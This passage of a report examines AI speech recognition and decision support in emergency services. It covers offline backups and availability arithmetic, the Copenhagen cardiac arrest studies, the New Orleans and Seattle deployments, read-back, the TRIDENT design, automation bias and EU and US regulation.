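When the connection returns, the device should send short text entries before the much larger audio files. Each entry needs a unique number so that the server can ignore a second copy. Otherwise, a repeated transmission could record one dose of adrenaline as two. The number doesn't help if the paramedic thinks the entry is lost and dictates it again, so the screen should show that the device has saved the entry but not yet sent it.

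Conflicting versions of a transcript are harder to handle. Suppose the local recogniser writes "intramuscularly" and the paramedic corrects it to "intravenously" while offline. Later, a cloud recogniser transcribes the stored audio and also writes "intramuscularly". Software that always keeps the newest version would erase the correction. A safer system would keep both versions, give the paramedic's correction priority and ask someone to check the difference. It would also store what the screen showed at the time, because the crew may have acted on it.

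### What a local backup adds to availability

The earlier example put the availability of a cloud assistant at 0.983 in normal conditions and 0.30 in a disaster. With a local backup, the user has no assistant only when both fail. If the failures are independent:

availability = 1 − (1 − cloud) × (1 − local)

A backup that works 97% of the time raises availability in normal conditions to about 0.9995 (1 − 0.017 × 0.03) and cuts the time without an assistant from 148 hours a year to about four and a half. In the disaster, it raises availability from 0.30 to about 0.98 (1 − 0.70 × 0.03).

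A shared power supply removes most of this benefit. Suppose the disaster area has power 40% of the time, and both the cell tower and the local server depend on it. While the power is on, the cloud works 75% of the time, which gives the same 0.30 overall, and the local server works 97% of the time:

0.40 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.03) ≈ 0.40

The backup now raises availability from 0.30 to only 0.40, rather than to 0.98. In normal conditions, if the shared supply works 99.5% of the time, availability is about 0.995, and the user is without an assistant for about 47 hours a year.

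A battery lets the local server run without the shared power supply until the charge runs out. Ten hours of battery power would cover a short power cut, but only about 8% of one that lasts five days. A shared software fault can also stop both the local and cloud systems, for example if the local app can't start without signing in to the failed cloud service.

Availability also counts wrong answers as successes. If the two models were as accurate as the ones Jalili Torkamani and Zarin tested, the hybrid system in the disaster example with independent failures would answer 98% of requests but get only about a third right:

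0.30 × 0.72 + 0.70 × 0.97 × 0.19 ≈ 0.34

Making the backup work 99.9% of the time would raise that share by less than one percentage point. A local model as accurate as the cloud model would raise it to about 70%.

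## Live use in emergency services: trials, human checks and rules

A local backup can keep an assistant running, but a person still has to decide whether to act on its output. Most studies have tested the software alone, on recordings. Emergency services in New Orleans, Copenhagen and Seattle have used AI on live calls, where the result also depends on how dispatchers respond to the software.

### How many centres use AI, and for what

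The 42% figure that Carey reports for US emergency call centres comes from a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. It combines centres that are using, piloting or evaluating AI, so a centre that is only comparing products counts as much as one that transcribes every call. Several respondents may have worked at the same centre. A random sample of 740 people would have a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points either way, but that doesn't cover the bias that arises if people with an interest in AI are more likely to answer.

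Companies that sell to emergency services have produced some of the other evidence. NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) describes a survey by NENA, the main US association for 911 staff, and Carbyne, which supplies cloud software to call centres. The survey found more outages and more openness to AI than before. It had 1,379 respondents, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance staff. PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*, based on 1,975 public safety workers, concludes that agencies are adopting AI without consistent policies or training. PowerDMS sells policy and training management software, so it benefits from that conclusion.

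Many centres first use AI on non-emergency calls. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) links this to staff shortages. Firehouse reports that Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts also plans to offer callers several languages.

On emergency calls, AI mostly assists the call-taker. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes software that transcribes a call live, picks out keywords and shows the call-taker a written alert. Some products also notify others automatically, such as a police centre that monitors cameras. This makes a wrong word more serious. If the software writes "gun" when the caller said "gum", police may receive an alert before the call-taker notices the mistake.

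### Duplicate crash calls in New Orleans

New Orleans lets AI speak to some emergency callers without a call-taker on the line. After a highway crash, dozens of drivers may report the same accident and keep other callers waiting. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes how the city uses a Carbyne tool to screen these calls. The tool can answer only if every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It then checks whether the caller is reporting that crash. If so, it can give an update. Otherwise, it passes the call to a person.

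In July 2026, a newspaper headline suggested that AI would replace people in answering 911 calls. The city's 911 agency, which had used the tool for about two years, replied that it uses the tool for no other type of call and that safeguards let callers reach a person.

These conditions limit the harm that a recognition error can do, because most callers never reach the tool. The remaining danger is that the recogniser misses new information from a caller near a known crash, such as a driver who has stopped breathing or a second collision. Traffic noise is likely on such calls, and without the new detail the call could look like a duplicate. To measure that risk, the agency would need to publish how often the tool wrongly treated a new emergency as a known crash.

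### The Copenhagen studies of cardiac arrest calls

Researchers in Copenhagen ran AI software on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, 918 of which concerned a cardiac arrest outside hospital. They compared the software's output with what the dispatchers had recognised at the time (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019, *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls*).

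| Measure | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 33.0% | 20.9% |
| Median time to recognition | 54 seconds | 44 seconds |

The software found about 106 more arrests than the dispatchers but also raised about 1,600 more false alarms, or roughly 15 for each extra arrest. False alarms outnumber real ones because cardiac arrests are rare:

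share of alarms that are real = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s = 0.841 is the share of arrests that the software detects, p = 0.0085 is the share of calls that concern an arrest, and f = 0.027 is the share of other calls that trigger a false alarm. With these values, about 21% of alarms are real. More than 99% of calls do not concern an arrest, so even an f of 2.7% produces many false alarms.

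A randomised trial then tested whether the software helped dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest on live calls (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*). The software analysed 169,049 calls and identified 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for about half of those, chosen at random.

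| | Alert shown | No alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. A standard calculation from these counts puts the effect of the alert between about 2 points worse and 7 points better. The trial therefore doesn't show that the alerts are useless, and a larger one might have found a modest benefit.

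The difference was small partly because the dispatchers had little room to improve. The trial compared only calls in which the software suspected a cardiac arrest, and in those calls the dispatchers recognised nine out of ten arrests without help. Across all confirmed arrests in the trial, the software again detected more than dispatchers working without alerts, 85.0% against 77.5%. But an alert can help only when the software recognises an arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise miss.

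Dispatchers also had reason to distrust the alerts, since only one in eight was for a confirmed cardiac arrest. The alerts came without reasons, so a dispatcher who disagreed with one had nothing further to check. Some alerts probably also arrived after the dispatcher had already recognised the arrest. The trial can't separate these explanations, but it shows why a service should test dispatchers and software together before expecting the software to improve care.

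### AI prompts on Seattle's medical calls

Seattle uses software from Corti, the Danish company whose technology the Copenhagen researchers studied, for a different purpose. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that the Seattle Fire Department signed a data-sharing agreement with the company in 2019. The department says it first used the AI only to review finished calls. Since December 2023, the software has monitored all medical 911 calls and prompted dispatchers to transfer some of them to a nurse line in Texas run by the city's ambulance contractor.

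A false cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen usually takes up some of a dispatcher's time or sends unneeded help. A false prompt in Seattle can delay help for someone who needs it, because ambulances that the nurses order are exempt from the city's normal time limits and callers can wait hours. In 2022, before the AI prompts began, a 71-year-old woman waited more than ten hours after a transfer to the nurse line and was later found dead. Her case shows the danger of a wrong transfer.

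The prompts seem to have influenced dispatchers. In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected the figure to 32%. Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers use the line at more similar rates, but that didn't happen. The increase alone doesn't show whether the prompts helped dispatchers find suitable patients or persuaded them to transfer people who needed an ambulance. The city would have to track patients' outcomes to find out, and it wasn't tracking how long patients waited for an ambulance ordered by a nurse.

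In 2019, a city technology officer warned the department about bias and recommended, among other things, that it plan to share details with the public, according to the Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Her memo covered bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), and the department hadn't addressed it when live use began. Accents can raise a recogniser's error rate, and a stroke can slur a patient's speech. If the recogniser misses the words that describe a serious symptom, the software may classify the call as minor. No public figures show whether this happens in Seattle.

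The department confirmed in May 2026 that it had not told callers or the public about the prompts, and that it had no measurements to share of how they affect patients. It had also not submitted them for the review that a city ordinance requires for some surveillance technologies. The department says dispatchers have the final say and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti said its role is to support trained dispatchers and that it is not allowed to use Seattle's calls to train models for other customers.

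At a council hearing in September 2026, fire chief Harold Scoggins repeated that the decision "still rests with the dispatcher". Officials added that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). By November, experts were calling on the department to suspend the prompts until a public evaluation was complete.

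Letting dispatchers make the final decision is a safeguard, but its value depends on how often they reject bad prompts. The department could measure this by having clinicians review a random sample of transferred calls without knowing whether the software had prompted the transfer. It could then compare the results for callers with and without strong accents.

### Transcription by Seattle's ambulance crews

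The department handled its next Corti product more openly. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a trial, planned to last at least six months from August 2026, in which an app transcribes what crews and patients say. Crews tell patients about the app where possible, and patients can refuse it. The process has several steps:

1. The crew takes handwritten notes, which remain the authoritative record.
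2. The app transcribes the conversation, and a crew member corrects the transcript.
3. A language model puts the medical details into a template, with links back to the transcript.
4. The crew member checks the template and copies the details into the patient's record.

Correcting the transcript before the language model uses it is sensible, because an error is easier to spot in its original sentence than in a form. But two checks don't necessarily catch twice as many errors. If each check caught 80% of errors independently, only 4% would remain:

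(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04

If the same tired paramedic does both checks and misses the same plausible but wrong drug name each time, close to 20% of errors could remain.

The handwritten notes can be used as an independent check on the app. They also solve much of the connection problem, because the app runs in Corti's cloud and a crew without a signal can carry on with pen and paper. But the department hopes the app will save time, and crews may write less by hand once they trust it, which would make the notes less useful as a check and as a backup.

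Audio recordings aren't kept in the trial, which protects patients' privacy but means that a paramedic who doubts a word an hour later can't listen to it again. The template's links lead only to the transcript, which may contain the same error. The department also expects the app to correct the spelling of medications. That would help with spellings such as "adrenalin", but if the app mishears a drug name, correct spelling makes the mistake harder to notice.

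### Read-back, stored audio and manual procedures

In read-back, the person who receives a message repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects it. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) studied this practice in *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, monitoring 822 calls from hospital laboratories and finding errors in 29 (3.5%). Those errors occurred between people, and a speech recogniser in a noisy ambulance can make far more.

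Read-back catches a recogniser's error only if a person or the assistant reads the transcript aloud. A dispatcher who repeats an address from memory confirms only having heard it correctly, and the transcript may still contain the wrong street. With the adrenaline order, the assistant could read out "one milligram, adrenaline, intramuscularly", and the paramedic would hear that the route was wrong.

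A system that handles doses should require the speaker to repeat the dose and route, because two of the assistants in the freight negotiation test sometimes treated a stray "ok" as agreement. Saying numbers digit by digit ("one five", "five zero") helps to distinguish 15 from 50. Read-back takes several seconds, so crews should reserve it for details where one wrong word can cause serious harm, such as doses, routes, allergies and addresses.

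Some details need checking after the conversation. If the service stores the audio with the text, a timestamp for each word lets a reader find a doubtful phrase in the recording within seconds. Software can also highlight words with low confidence scores, but these scores miss many errors, so staff shouldn't assume that the other words are correct. A service can reduce the privacy risk of storing recordings by encrypting them and deleting them once staff have checked the record.

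Every service also needs a procedure for working without the software. Call-takers need printed question cards and a way to reach human interpreters, and crews need paper forms and dose charts. Staff should be able to start the procedure without waiting for the supplier to announce an outage, because Microsoft announced its November 2026 outage about an hour and a half after it began. Regular practice with the software switched off would show whether the cards are up to date and how much slower the work becomes. A centre could practise during a quiet shift, with a supervisor ready to turn the software back on.

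### TRIDENT, a design for calls that software can't transcribe

*TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) describes a system for Caribbean emergency centres that uses a poor transcript as a reason to bring in a person sooner, whereas most systems treat one as a failure. Under stress, many speakers in the region shift from standard English towards a creole that recognisers handle badly. The paper cites research in which Whisper's large model got 89% of words wrong in Jamaican Patois, and a smaller model with extra training still got 30% wrong.

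The design gives dispatchers three kinds of information about a call:

- how confident the recogniser is in the transcript
- how urgent the words are, according to a language model
- how distressed the voice sounds, judged from its pitch and other features

A call with low confidence and high distress moves up the queue so that a dispatcher can listen directly. The urgency score covers people who report an emergency calmly by adding points for the type of hazard, the threat to life, the number of people and whether they are especially vulnerable. In the paper's example, "Pickney dem trap inna di fire" (children are trapped in the fire) scores 80 out of 100, while a pothole scores 10. Dispatchers still make the medical decisions.

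The system calculates confidence for a whole passage as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its N tokens:

confidence = exp[(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ)]

The system treats a transcript as unreliable if its confidence score is below 0.7, and sends the call for immediate human review if the score is below 0.4. Because the score is an average over the whole passage, it can hide one doubtful word. Suppose the adrenaline order has six tokens, five with a probability of 0.95 and the last, "intravenously", with 0.3. The score is about 0.78, so the order passes even though the route is very uncertain. The score is useful for deciding which calls need a human listener, but a medical record also needs a warning for each doubtful word.

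The distress measure also has weaknesses. Galbraith and colleagues cite a study in which software recognised emotions correctly 63% of the time on a standard research collection but only 45.6% on real emergency calls. Noise could also lower the recogniser's confidence when the caller isn't distressed. A calm caller whose words the recogniser gets wrong with high confidence is most at risk, because none of the three signals would show a problem.

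Galbraith and colleagues intend the whole system to run offline on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, so that it keeps working during a hurricane. This is ambitious because the system includes a medium-sized Whisper model and a language model with 8 billion parameters, while CognitiveEMS barely kept up with live speech using the smallest Whisper model on a similar computer. The paper leaves tests on Caribbean emergency calls to future work. *TRIDENT* is a useful plan for handling failed transcription, but there is no evidence yet that it gets help to callers faster.

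### Over-reliance and lost practice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. In *Automation bias*, a review of the medical evidence, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found that when decision-support software gave wrong advice, users were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people working without it. The pooled studies didn't involve emergency dispatch, but a dispatcher with callers waiting has even less time to question a fluent transcript.

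A more accurate recogniser can make its users less careful. Suppose an old system makes ten serious errors in every 1,000 records and staff catch 90% of them, so one remains. A new system makes two, but staff have come to trust it and catch only half, so the finished records still contain one. A service can test for this by putting known errors into practice transcripts and counting how many of them staff catch.

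Staff may also lose skills that they no longer use. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this among doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

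Call-takers could lose practice in a similar way if software always picks out the address, suggests the next question and writes the summary. They would then be least prepared when a storm cuts off the software and brings more calls. This is a reason for them to practise without the software even in years when it never fails.

### Rules in the European Union and the United States

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical crews or set their priorities, or to triage emergency patients. Cardiac arrest alerts like Copenhagen's would probably count as high-risk, as would prompts like Seattle's if a European service used them. A program that only transcribes a call for the record may not, because the Act exempts some narrow tasks that don't materially influence a decision.

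The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical records and make the systems suitably accurate and robust, for example through backup plans. It sets no maximum word error rate. Suppliers must also design the systems so that people can oversee them and are aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems to help make decisions about people must tell those people, which Seattle didn't do for its callers.

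These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. European services can therefore buy and use such systems before the high-risk duties apply, although privacy and medical device laws may already cover them.

The United States has no comparable national law, and no binding US standard appears to set a maximum error rate or minimum availability for speech recognition in 911 centres. Federal reliability rules require companies that carry 911 calls to certify each year that they have taken reasonable steps on backup power, separate cable routes and network monitoring. These rules cover call delivery, so a centre could receive every call while its cloud recogniser was down.

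Federal agencies have mostly published guidance. NTIA's *improving 911 operations with artificial intelligence* promotes live transcription and translation as ways to reduce call-takers' workload, and CISA's guide also describes what the tools can do. In September 2026, a House subcommittee considered the AI for Secure Networks Act, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, a page from APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff. The bill would require a study of how AI affects telecommunications network security but would not set a standard for 911 software.

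US centres therefore have to set most of their requirements in contracts. A contract could specify a maximum error rate for addresses and drug names on the centre's own recordings, a time limit for each transcript and advance notice of any change to the model. It could also require the supplier to report every outage, including short ones that news outlets don't cover.
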